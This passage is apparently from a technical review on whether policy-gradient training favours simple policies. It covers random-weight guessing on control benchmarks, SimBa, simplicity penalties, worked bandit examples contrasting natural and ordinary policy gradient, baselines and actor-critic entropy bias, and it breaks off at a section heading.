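Even a perfect match between SGD and random draws would leave open whether the simple function is the right one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an account of how this depends on the amount of data. They model a trained network as the best way to compress the training labels. One first pays $L(p)$ bits to describe a model $p$, then pays for each label according to how badly $p$ predicts it. Leaving out the unavoidable cost of noise in the labels, the total for $N$ examples is

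$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p) ,$$

where $D(p)$ is the average number of wasted bits per label, measured as the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) from the true label probabilities to the model's. This is close to Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale. If $P(f)$ is about $2^{-K(f)}$, then the most probable function is the one with the smallest sum of its own description length and the cost of the data given that function.

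Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.5 bits more than necessary to encode each label, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and uses only 0.1 bits more than necessary per label. The better rule gives the shorter total description once the number of examples, $N$, exceeds $(1{,}000 - 100)/(0.5 - 0.1) = 2{,}250$. With fewer examples, a learner with a simplicity bias selects the crude rule.

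Whether that is good depends on the rules. If the simpler rule is a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them, more data helps because it favours the more complex rule based on the bird itself. But the simpler rule can also be the one we want. The alternative might be an elaborate rule that identifies where each picture came from and exploits local quirks, which predicts the training data slightly better but fails in a new place. In that case, simplicity bias protects the learner until there is enough data to favour the elaborate rule. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on digit images to which they had added misleading colours or memorisable watermarks. As the training set grew, the networks switched from one feature to another as the theory predicts. The pictures were partly artificial and the theory assumes examples from a fixed distribution, so the switching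 points would not carry over directly to a learner that changes its own data.

The strength of the bias also depends on the architecture. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers, the architecture behind language models, with MLPs, plain networks of fully connected layers. The task was parity, in which the network must determine whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the $d$ input bits is odd. Longer inputs make the task harder, and flipping some of the labels makes it noisy. Transformers handled noise better and overfitted less, but had trouble learning long parities even when these predicted the label very well and data were plentiful. MLPs showed the opposite pattern and kept improving with more data. Paren interprets this as a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. However, architecture wasn't the only difference. At the same width setting, the transformers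 had about 35 times as many parameters, and Paren trained them with dropout, weight decay and a different learning rate, all of which can affect overfitting.

With a fixed number of training steps, training the transformers on more distinct examples sometimes lowered their final accuracy. Their accuracy on the training data was also low, so they had not finished learning any rule, rather than having learned the wrong one. Increasing the number of steps along with the data reduced the effect but did not remove it. An experiment that compares SGD with random sampling using only networks that fit the training data perfectly would discard these runs.

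Parity functions are very simple when measured by description length. For $d = 20$ there are 184,756 possible hidden halves, so about 18 bits are enough to specify a particular parity, while the full table of outputs has over a million entries. Yet parities are a standard example of functions that are hard to learn by gradient descent. The bound on $P(f)$ permits this, since it allows simple functions to be rare.

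## Policy networks with random weights

The prior over functions, $P(f)$, depends only on the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the set of inputs, so the training method does not affect it. The small network with seven binary inputs therefore has the same strongly biased prior whether its output labels a picture or steers a robot left or right. Pakman and colleagues describe the bias as a property of the learning set-up alone, whereas generalisation also depends on the function the network is supposed to learn. For a policy, the environment and the reward determine this function but do not change the prior.

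Random policy networks should also favour simple functions, as long as their architecture has this bias. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), every architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which is visible in untrained networks and affects what they learn in training. A network then generalises when that level matches the complexity of the target. The level may not be low, and it may not suit a given control task.

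### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Because a policy's actions help determine its next observations, a simple map from observations to actions can produce complicated behaviour. For example, a car in a valley may have an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill. If it always pushes in the direction it is already moving, it swings back and forth in growing arcs until it gets over the top, even though this rule uses only the sign of the velocity. A complicated map can also produce simple behaviour. If a policy turns right at the first junction of a maze and reaches the exit, what the network would have done in the rest of the maze affects neither its behaviour nor its return.

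Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, worked out what smooth random networks do when they control an agent that moves through space. Nearby positions produce similar actions, so the agent at first travels in nearly a straight line. In the simplest case, its distance from that line after $t$ steps is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\, L_a L_\pi\, t^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the longest possible step, $L_a$ measures how strongly the action affects the next position, and $L_\pi$ how quickly the policy's action changes with position. With $\delta = 0.1$, $L_a = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.1$, the agent strays at most 0.5 units in its first 10 steps, during which it can travel 1 unit. By step 40 the bound is 8 units, twice the distance the agent can have covered, so it no longer rules anything out.

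In a simulated room with a barrier and a narrow gap, agents controlled by one fixed random network often missed the gap. Agents that drew a new random network at every step eventually drifted through it, though slowly. Adamczyk's networks choose actions deterministically. A policy-gradient learner samples its actions, so it would wander more, but its first trajectories are also its first training data. In supervised learning, a bias towards smooth functions doesn't change which training examples the network sees. In policy-gradient training, it can keep the learner from ever reaching a reward, so the prior may affect the outcome for reasons unrelated to how much weight space each good policy takes up.

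The observations a policy visits also affect any measurement of how simple it is. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained policy networks of 18 sizes with PPO on simulated walking and swimming tasks, and measured their complexity by counting how many regions a trajectory crossed per unit of length. Over training, this density rose by about 50 per cent when measured along trajectories from the finished policy, but fell when measured along trajectories from the current policy at each stage, because early trajectories were short and crossed many regions for their length.

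When Cohan and colleagues trained networks to imitate a finished PPO policy from recorded data, they did not see the general increase. The difference might arise because PPO learns from its own changing data, but they suspect that differences in the starting weights could also explain it. Region density doesn't measure description length, so the 50 per cent rise doesn't mean that PPO found policies 50 per cent harder to describe.

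### Control tasks solved without training

*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) tested policy networks without training them. For each of three small architectures, it sampled 10,000 networks, drawing every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ran each network for 20 episodes on five standard control tasks. In CartPole, the easiest task, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point per step, up to 200. More than 3 per cent of the networks with no hidden layer averaged above 195, the usual threshold for a solution, so solving the task takes about 33 random guesses.

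The other tasks were to swing a pendulum upright (Pendulum), swing up a two-jointed arm (Acrobot), and get an underpowered car out of a valley using either three possible actions (MountainCar) or a continuous range of them (MountainCarContinuous). The table gives the best average score among the 10,000 networks, with the 99.9th percentile in brackets.

| Task | Solved at | No hidden layer | Two hidden layers of 4 units |
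|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 (200.0) | 200.0 (200.0) |
| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 (−916.7) | −635.3 (−939.5) |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 (−144.2) | −123.3 (−149.2) |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0.0 (0.0) | 96.1 (73.5) |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 (−80.5) | −76.0 (−81.4) |

By these thresholds, guessing solved two of the five tasks and came close on two more. The distribution of scores is more informative than the best score. In CartPole, the number of networks falls steadily as the score rises, then jumps in the top bin. When the networks are ranked by average score, the scores rise smoothly, so a method that improves a policy in small steps should always find a slightly better one nearby. In MountainCar, most networks never get the car out of the valley, so they all receive the minimum score. When every trajectory earns the same return, the expected policy-gradient update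 is zero, so learning can't start until a run reaches the top by chance.

Small changes to the architecture also mattered. The networks in the table have no bias terms, the constants that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. With random bias terms, even the 99.9th percentile score in MountainCar dropped to −200, the minimum. Oller and colleagues found that bias terms lowered performance across the tasks, though usually by less. Evidently, a simple prior over policies isn't enough if it doesn't suit the task.

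These experiments also supply part of the missing comparison between policy gradient and random sampling. In CartPole, more than 300 networks in a batch of 10,000 random ones solve the task, and their policies could be compared with those that REINFORCE finds. Oller and colleagues trained nothing and recorded only scores, so their results don't show how the two sets of policies compare. The networks with hidden layers would suit this comparison better, because a CartPole network without one can only compare a weighted sum of four numbers with zero, so every policy it can represent is simple.

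Random search has also beaten gradient methods on harder problems. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) reports that on Atari games it often found better policies than several leading algorithms, including the policy-gradient method A3C. This seems to conflict with the idea that policy gradient finds whatever is common in weight space, since it should then have found any good policies that were common enough to find by guessing. But the scores come from different experiments with different budgets, and they don't show why A3C did worse.

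Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, turned random weight guessing into a numerical measure of how easy a task is. Policy information capacity is the mutual information between the weights $\Theta$ and the return $R$,

$$I(R;\Theta) = H(R) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(R \mid \Theta = \theta)\big] ,$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of all random networks always earn 1 and the other half always earn 0. Knowing the weights then removes all uncertainty about the return, and the capacity is 1 bit. If instead every network earns 1 on half of its episodes by luck, the returns are just as varied but the weights reveal nothing about them, so the capacity is zero. It is also zero if every network always fails.

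A variant, policy-optimal information capacity, replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for success. The probability of success is $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\eta}$, where $\eta$ sets how quickly the probability falls as the return $r$ drops below the maximum. Furuta and colleagues chose the $\eta$ that maximizes the capacity. They tested both measures on 12 control tasks, with 56 kinds of random policy network, 1,000 draws of each kind and 1,000 episodes per draw. The variant's correlation with the average performance of a mixture of trained algorithms was 0.81, compared with 0.37 for the variance of returns.

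Twelve tasks is a small sample, and the algorithms were too varied to isolate the effect of policy gradient. Still, random networks seem to provide a good deal of information about how learnable a task is. Their average score, however, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the trained algorithms' scores. Furuta and colleagues warn that their measures describe the region around the starting weights and may fail if the landscape changes later in training, or if training moves in directions that random draws represent poorly.

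Guessing weights from scratch becomes hopeless as networks grow, but random search can still work when it starts from a pretrained network. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random noise to the weights of language models, tested many noisy copies on a task, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Some of the gain came from better formatting, and some comparisons were between the vote of 50 copies and a single answer from the trained model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 noisy copies per model and, for 12 of 18 models, found copies that did better on school mathematics problems.

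These draws start from pretrained weights, so we can learn little about $P(f)$ from them. The good copies also differed from one another, since noise that helped on one task often hurt on others. We therefore can't tell from equal accuracy whether PPO finds the same functions as noise does.

### SimBa and the simplicity of untrained networks

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, tried to improve reinforcement learning by strengthening the prior's bias. Larger networks had often done worse in this field, and they suspected overfitting. Their architecture, SimBa, changes a plain MLP in three places. It rescales each observation using the mean and variance of everything seen so far. It then passes the result through residual blocks,

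$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(x_l)) ,$$

so that the input $x_l$ can travel straight through and the network adds non-linear corrections only where it needs them. LayerNorm rescales the activations within a layer to a standard range, and SimBa applies it once more before the output.

To measure simplicity, Lee and colleagues followed *Neural Redshift*. They fed an untrained network 90,000 points on a square grid, treated the outputs as a greyscale image, and split the image into waves of different frequencies. With $\tilde f(k)$ for the strength of frequency $k$, the complexity is the average frequency,

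$$c(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)} .$$

An image made only of frequency 1 has complexity 1, and one with equal parts of frequencies 1 and 9 has complexity 5. The simplicity score is the average of $1/c(f)$ over 100 random initialisations, where $c(f)$ is the complexity. SimBa scored higher than the MLP and two other architectures designed for large networks.

SimBa also earned higher returns than the MLP. On three tasks with a simulated humanoid, Lee and colleagues widened the networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. The MLP got worse as it grew, while SimBa kept improving. On a harder set of humanoid and dog tasks, replacing the MLP with SimBa raised the average return by 570 points for the algorithm SAC, 480 for DDPG and 170 for TD-MPC2.

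All three are off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience that earlier versions of the policy generated. SAC and DDPG are also actor-critic methods, which train a second network, the critic, to predict returns. They then adjust the policy network, the actor, towards actions for which the critic predicts high returns. REINFORCE doesn't do this. SimBa's gains from size came from enlarging the critic. Enlarging the actor tended to lower the return, so the growth curves are mainly evidence about the critic.

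The evidence for PPO comes from one environment, Craftax, a game of survival and crafting. Over a billion steps, PPO with SimBa learned to make iron tools sooner than PPO with an MLP and defeated difficult enemies in far fewer steps. Both the actor and the critic used SimBa, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

Across 12 architectures of about 4.5 million parameters each, the correlation between simplicity score and average return with SAC was 0.54. Among those that rescale observations as SimBa does, it was 0.79. Removing this rescaling raised the simplicity score but badly hurt performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score doesn't reflect the benefit of rescaling because it is computed on evenly spaced inputs, whereas real observations are unevenly distributed and change during training.

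Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that training samples from the prior. Lee and colleagues define simplicity bias by the functions that training ends at, but they measure it with the score of untrained networks because the changing data make the endpoints hard to compare. They justify this with earlier studies that found the two to be related, including that of Valle Pérez and colleagues, but it is unclear whether that relation holds when the data change. SimBa's components also do more than alter the prior. For example, layer normalisation keeps activations at a steady scale, which can make training more stable whatever functions the network favours at the start. Showing that training samples from the prior would require the frequencies of the final policies, which can't be worked out from returns. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025)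 found that removing connections from large networks raised both the simplicity score and performance, but this correlation doesn't show that training samples from the prior either.

### Penalising complicated policies

A more direct approach is to make the policy simpler during training and see what happens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure complexity along a line between two real inputs. They blend one input gradually into the other, record how the network's output changes, and fit a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family with one member $T_k$ for each degree $k$. If $c_k$ is the coefficient of $T_k$, the effective degree is

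$$\text{ED} = \sum_k k\,|c_k| .$$

An output with $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_3 = 0.1$ has an effective degree of $0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$. Averaging the effective degree over many pairs of inputs gives a score for the network. The score is differentiable, so one can add it to the training loss as a penalty.

Zhang and colleagues added this penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to the actor in PPO but not to the critic. They trained agents on 500 levels of each of four Procgen games, whose levels a program generates, and tested them on unseen levels. Training lasted 50 million steps, or 100 million for Fruitbot. In averages over three runs per game, the penalty gave higher final returns on the unseen levels of Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot, and faster learning in Jumper. The returns are plotted but not tabulated, and three runs per game is few for reinforcement learning.

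Unlike the SimBa results, this experiment intervenes on the policy itself, under a policy-gradient method, and tests generalisation. It supports the view that simpler policies generalise better in these games. It provides little evidence about whether PPO favours simpler policies without a penalty, and if adding one still helps, PPO's own bias towards simplicity must be weaker than would be useful. The penalty may also work partly by keeping the agent's choices random for longer, which helps exploration, since a policy that gives every action the same probability everywhere has an effective degree of zero.

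The choice of inputs also affected how well the penalty worked. When Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with the penalty, its accuracy rose from 87.8 to 90.8 per cent, but when they measured the effective degree between images of random noise, accuracy was 87.3 per cent. For a policy, the realistic inputs are the observations it currently visits, so the penalty changes as the agent learns.

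They also built a case in which simplicity is unhelpful. Each picture combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. The network used the digit with or without the penalty. With the penalty, its accuracy was 99.9 per cent, but fell to 48 per cent, about chance, when they scrambled the digits.

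## Choosing among a few actions: policy gradient worked by hand

To see what policy gradient adds to the prior over policies, it helps to take the network away. A bandit (the name comes from slot machines) is a problem with a single situation and a short list of actions, each with its own reward. Give the learner one weight $\theta_a$ for each action and let a softmax turn the weights into probabilities:

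$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta_b}} .$$

In this setup, no action is simpler than another, so any preference among equally good actions must come from the starting weights or the training method.

### Two right answers and a wrong one

Suppose a learner gives one of three answers, with starting probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The first two answers are right and earn 1, and the third earns 0. The average reward is $V = \pi_1 + \pi_2$, which reaches its maximum when $\pi_3 = 0$, no matter how the probability is split between the first two answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that, for language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards, every policy that gives only correct answers is equally optimal.

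The analogue of random sampling is to draw answers from the starting policy and discard the wrong ones. Each remaining answer is the first with probability $0.2/0.3 = 2/3$ and the second with probability 1/3.

One way to train this learner is natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how far it moves the action probabilities instead of how far it moves the weights. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, describe it as the prototype for PPO. In a bandit, the exact update with step size $\eta$ is very simple:

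$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \eta\, r(a) .$$

The logits of both right answers increase by $\eta$ at every step, so $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ never changes. Since $\pi_1/\pi_2 = e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2}$, the ratio stays at two to one throughout training. After five steps with $\eta = 1$, the probabilities are 0.656, 0.328 and 0.015, and they approach 2/3, 1/3 and 0. So natural policy gradient converges to the same distribution that conditioning on reward gives.

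Ordinary policy gradient follows the derivative of $V$ with respect to the weights, which is $\pi_a\,(r(a) - V)$. For the two right answers this equals $\pi_a(1-V)$. Write $Z$ for the sum in the softmax, so that $\pi_a = e^{\theta_a}/Z$, and let the steps be small enough to treat training as continuous. Then for both right answers

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, e^{-\theta_a} = -e^{-\theta_a}\, \pi_a (1-V) = -\frac{1-V}{Z} .$$

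The right-hand side is the same for $a = 1$ and $a = 2$, so the difference $e^{-\theta_1} - e^{-\theta_2}$ stays constant. If the starting weights are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, that difference is $5 - 10 = -5$. The wrong answer's probability can only go to 0 if $\theta_1$ grows without limit. Then $e^{-\theta_1}$ approaches 0 and $e^{-\theta_2}$ approaches 5, so $\theta_2$ levels off and the first answer's probability approaches 1.

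The three weights also have a constant sum, because the three derivatives add up to zero. Together the two constants determine the whole path:

| Wrong answer | First right answer | Second right answer | Ratio of first to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 23.4% | 59.6% | 17.0% | 3.5 |
| 6.7% | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6 |
| 1.7% | 90.1% | 8.2% | 11 |
| 0.07% | 98.0% | 1.9% | 51 |

The policy takes a long time to reach its final state. If we measure training time as the step size multiplied by the number of steps, the probability of the wrong answer falls to 6.7 per cent after about 14 units, but the probability of the second right answer takes about 2,800 to fall below 1 per cent. Stopping when the reward levelled off would therefore give a policy somewhere in the middle of the table.

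So two methods with the same objective, the same start and no noise reach different solutions. The difference comes from the factor $\pi_a$ in the ordinary gradient, which natural policy gradient divides out. The learner gives the first answer twice as often, so the ordinary gradient updates that answer's weight by twice as much, which makes the learner give it even more often.

Supervised learning can produce the same effect, though. A supervised learner trained to put its probability on either of two acceptable labels would maximise $\log V$ instead of $V$. Its gradient is the gradient of $V$ divided by $V$, so it would follow the same path at a different speed. Also, the two-to-one ratio here is between answers within one policy, whereas the Bayesian posterior $P_B$ is a distribution over functions from many random networks. The example is therefore an analogue of the match between SGD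 and random sampling, and can't confirm or refute it.

Its first half does generalise. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that exact natural policy gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes continuous time and a separate probability for every action in every state. It measures closeness by KL divergence, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits. In the example, the divergence from the start is 1.20 for the two-to-one split and 1.61 for the policy that always gives the first answer. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) proves a similar theorem for a variant that measures distance between the frequencies of state-action pairs. Neither theorem covers neural networks, where changing the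 policy in one state changes it in others.

Lochab and colleagues study the second half, the concentration on one answer, in GRPO. This algorithm samples a group of $K$ answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the group's average. For two correct answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, they derive the expected change in one update as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^{+} K\, \big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big) ,$$

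where $A^{+}$ is the score that every correct answer in the group receives. Whichever answer is ahead pulls further ahead, and the pull strengthens as the gap widens. If the whole group is correct, $A^{+}$ is zero and nothing moves, so the drift depends on the learner still making some mistakes.

Sampling can also make the loss of an answer permanent. An answer with probability 0.01 appears in a group of eight only about 8 per cent of the time, and it gets no credit when it doesn't appear. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues started GRPO with all of them equally likely. The exact gradient would have kept them equal by symmetry, but under GRPO one got ahead by chance in an early batch, and the policy collapsed onto it.

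### A learner that sees only what it picks

The exact updates require the reward that every action would have earned. In practice, a policy-gradient learner observes rewards only for the actions it takes, so its training data depend on its policy.

Take two actions that pay 1 and 0.5, start with even odds, and use natural policy gradient with a step size of 1. The learner samples one action. To make the sampled update equal the exact one on average, it divides the reward by the action's probability:

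$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \frac{r(a)}{\pi(a)} \quad \text{for the sampled action only.}$$

Suppose the first pick is the worse action, which happens half the time. Its weight rises by $0.5/0.5 = 1$, so its probability rises to 0.731. If the learner picks it again, its weight rises by $0.5/0.731 = 0.684$ and its probability to 0.843. The next values are 0.907, 0.944 and 0.966. The probability of picking the worse action every single time is the product

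$$0.5 \times 0.731 \times 0.843 \times 0.907 \times 0.944 \times 0.966 \times \cdots \approx 0.242 .$$

The probability of never trying the better action is an infinite product of numbers below 1. This product is above zero because the better action's probability shrinks by roughly 40 per cent at each step, which makes the sum of those probabilities finite. In about 24 per cent of runs, the learner never tries the better action, and its probability of choosing the worse one keeps rising.

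That figure is a lower bound on the failures, because a run can also try both actions and then settle on the wrong one. After the learner picks the better action once, the worse one has a probability of 0.119. If the learner picks the worse one next, that action's weight rises by $0.5/0.119 = 4.2$ and its probability rises to 90 per cent. Dividing by $\pi(a)$ keeps the average update correct, but it makes the update very large when the chosen action was unlikely.

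Ordinary policy gradient has no such division. With the same rewards, starting policy and step size, picking the worse action raises its log-odds only by the current probability of the better action, so the steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. The table gives the chance that every pick so far has been the worse action.

| Number of picks | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
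|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| 5 | 26.4% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 24.4% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 24.2% | 0.6% |
| no limit | 24.2% | 0% |

This reverses the ranking from the first example. Natural policy gradient keeps the ratio that conditioning on reward gives, but only when it uses every action's reward. When it uses sampled rewards instead, it is the method that can get permanently stuck on a bad action.

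The permanent trap appears only when the learner samples actions from its own policy, and noise alone does not cause it. We can separate the two by letting a fair coin choose the actions while the learner updates as before, dividing by the coin's probability of 0.5. The better action's log-odds then go up by 2 or down by 1, each with probability one half. A run can still see the worse action ten times in a row, but the coin's odds never change. The average gain is 0.5 per step, so in the long run the learner is certain to settle on the better action. A learner that sees both rewards at every step makes the same average gain without the noise, and puts 99.3 per cent probability on the better action after ten steps.

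Subtracting a baseline, a number $b$, from every reward before updating also removes the trap. This leaves the average update unchanged, because lowering all the rewards equally doesn't alter which action is better or by how much. With $b = 0.75$, which is between the two rewards, picking the better action raises its weight by $0.25/\pi$, and picking the worse action lowers its weight by $0.25/\pi$. Since $\pi$ is at most 1, every update moves the log-odds towards the better action by at least 0.25. After 20 steps the better action has a probability of at least 99.3 per cent in every run.

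### What baselines change

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, worked out much of this. The usual explanation for baselines is that they reduce the variance of the updates, and Chung and colleagues set out to show that this can't be the whole story. They ran natural policy gradient on two actions that pay 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. The effective rewards are then 2 and 1, which is the example above on a doubled scale. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 per cent ended at the worse action, with larger steps giving more failures. They prove that the probability of choosing the worse action forever is positive for any negative baseline. (The explicit lower bound they give is zero at an even start, so the product has to be worked out directly there.)

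Chung and colleagues then compared baselines that produce the same variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline give the same variance. They tested such a pair on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starting probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 per cent. The lower baseline sometimes led to the action with reward 0.7, while all 15 runs with the higher one found the best action. Even the minimum-variance baseline led some runs to the wrong action, and they prove that this can happen while another baseline with more variance is certain to succeed. The difference depends on whether the baseline exceeds the second-best reward. If it is below that reward, trying the second-best action makes that action more likely.

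Another experiment used a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up with a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave better returns and kept the actions more random, though those runs had not fully converged by the end. The experiment used exact action values, so errors in estimating them can't explain the difference.

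Choosing a baseline between the best and second-best rewards requires knowledge that a learner normally lacks. In practice, people usually subtract an estimate of the policy's average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that sampled natural policy gradient reaches a globally optimal policy when the baseline is the true average. The reason is easy to see with two actions, because the average always lies between their rewards. The paper finds that the variance can still be unbounded with this baseline, and attributes the success to less aggressive updates.

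Mei and colleagues had already defined aggressiveness as the committal rate, which measures how fast the total probability of the other actions vanishes if the learner samples the same action forever. If that probability vanishes like $1/t^{\alpha}$ after $t$ steps, the rate is $\alpha$. A learner is certain to find the best action only if its rate is at most 1 for every inferior action. Ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, so the probability of sampling another action shrinks like $1/t$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ is infinite, so the learner keeps sampling other actions. Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, and Mei and colleagues prove that it has a positive probability of ending at any of the available actions.

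They also prove a trade-off. Without outside information that separates good actions from bad ones, a method either is certain to find the optimum but converges no faster than $1/t$, or converges faster but sometimes fails. They suggest this is why PPO and its relatives give such different results with different random seeds. Their theorems assume noiseless rewards and leave out PPO's clipping, batches and learned baseline, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The trade-off does justify the common habit of running several seeds and keeping the best. If each run fails 22 per cent of the time, five independent runs would all fail about once in 1,900 attempts.

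A run stuck on the action with reward 0.5 misses the required return, so it drops out of the comparison between $P_{\text{PG}}$ and random sampling. Runs can also get stuck on one of two equally good actions, and those runs stay in. If both actions have reward 1 and start out equally likely, with a step size of 1 and no baseline, exact natural policy gradient keeps the odds even forever. Sampled natural policy gradient picks the same action at every step in about 82 per cent of runs, split evenly between the two actions. All of these runs get the maximum return, and early luck alone decides which policy they end with.

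This implicit bias favours committed policies, not simple ones in particular. Whether a network would turn it into a preference for simple policies depends on which behaviours get the early lead. If random networks mostly start with simple behaviour, feedback that amplifies the early lead could strengthen a simplicity bias, but it could equally amplify a lead that arose by chance.

### High-entropy policies under actor-critic training

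Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, seem at first to contradict all this. In their theorem, a policy-gradient method with no exploration bonus favors the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which chooses evenly among all the optimal actions in each state.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the policy must be a softmax of a linear function of the state, with weights that start at zero so that every action is equally likely at first. The expected reward and the expected next state must be linear in the features that describe a state and an action. Some optimal policy must also be able to reach every state from every other state, because the agent learns from one continuous trajectory with no resets.

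The method alternates between two jobs. The critic lets the current policy run for a while and estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. The actor then adds those estimates, multiplied by a step size, to its weights. With $k$ actions and a discount factor $\gamma$ (how much a reward loses in value for each step of delay), Hu and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\text{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) \le \ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

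at every iteration $i$, where $\bar\pi$ is the high-entropy optimal policy and the KL divergence is an average over the states that $\bar\pi$ visits. If the policy ever dropped one of the optimal actions completely in such a state, the left-hand side would be infinite. The bound rules that out.

The actor avoids the trap because the critic estimates values for all the actions, including those the policy rarely takes. This makes the actor behave much like the learner that sees both rewards each time. Before each of $t$ actor updates, the critic collects a number of steps that grows slightly faster than $t^2$. The guarantee requires about $1/\epsilon^{16}$ steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the best value, which is $10^{16}$ steps for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

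The bound is also loose. With four actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 101. In a problem with one state and two optimal actions, that would allow the probability of one of them to fall below $10^{-88}$. Hu and colleagues call the bias weak because it keeps the policy within some distance of $\bar\pi$ but does not bring it to $\bar\pi$. They point out that the constants behind it can be bad, using the example of a lock that opens only after a precise sequence of actions. If the sequence has 20 actions and a policy takes each with probability 0.95, the lock opens 36 per cent of the time. Halving each of those probabilities, which looks like a modest change, reduces this to about three times in ten million.

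Müller and Cayci note that the theorem doesn't identify the final policy, whereas their own result does for exact gradients. They appear to misread $k$, the number of actions, as the number of iterations, which would make the bound grow during training when it is actually fixed.

A high-entropy policy can be more complex than a low-entropy one. Suppose the optimal actions are A or B in one state, A or C in a second, and A or D in a third. Always choosing A is optimal and very short to describe. The high-entropy optimal policy mixes A with a different action in each state, so its description has to list those actions. A method that prefers the high-entropy policy has an implicit bias against the simplest solution.

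### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of $P_{\text{PG}}$ with random networks that reach the same return, although the supervised comparison that Mingard and colleagues published in 2020 could serve as a template.

The nearest work builds the posterior but uses it for something else. *Stochastic Particle-Optimization Sampling and the Non-Asymptotic Convergence Theory* (2018) gives policy weights a probability proportional to

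$$e^{J(\theta)/\alpha}\, p(\theta) ,$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $p$ the prior over weights, and $\alpha$ a constant that sets how strongly return counts. With $\alpha = 10$, a policy that earns 10 more than another gets 2.7 times the weight, other things equal. The paper trains 16 small policy networks together, with an algorithm whose purpose is to draw from this distribution. That makes sampling the goal of the method, and leaves open whether ordinary policy gradient, which has no such goal, ends up with similar policies. Elliott and colleagues prove where a posterior of this general kind concentrates and compare the prediction with the stages of a training run, which is a different question from how often each final policy occurs.

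The bandit examples suggest that a direct test would have to specify the type of gradient (ordinary or natural), the baseline and the stopping time, since changing any one of these can change $P_{\text{PG}}$ on the same task. In the supervised experiments, several variants of SGD came close to the same posterior, probably because some functions took up vastly more weight space than others. In the three-answer example, one right answer has only twice the starting probability of the other, a difference small enough for the training method to outweigh. In a policy network, the differences in starting probability between functions could be large enough to outweigh the effects of the training method. Comparing ordinary and natural policy gradient from the same random starts would help to show whether they are.

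## Linear control and chain-following: theorems on what policy gradient generalises

A bandit has only one state, so it can't show how a learner will act in a new one. That requires tasks with several steps, and researchers have proved results for two kinds, steering a linear system and following a chain of links to its end. In both, how the learner acts in new states depends heavily on which states it encountered in training.

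### Controllers that agree in training and differ elsewhere

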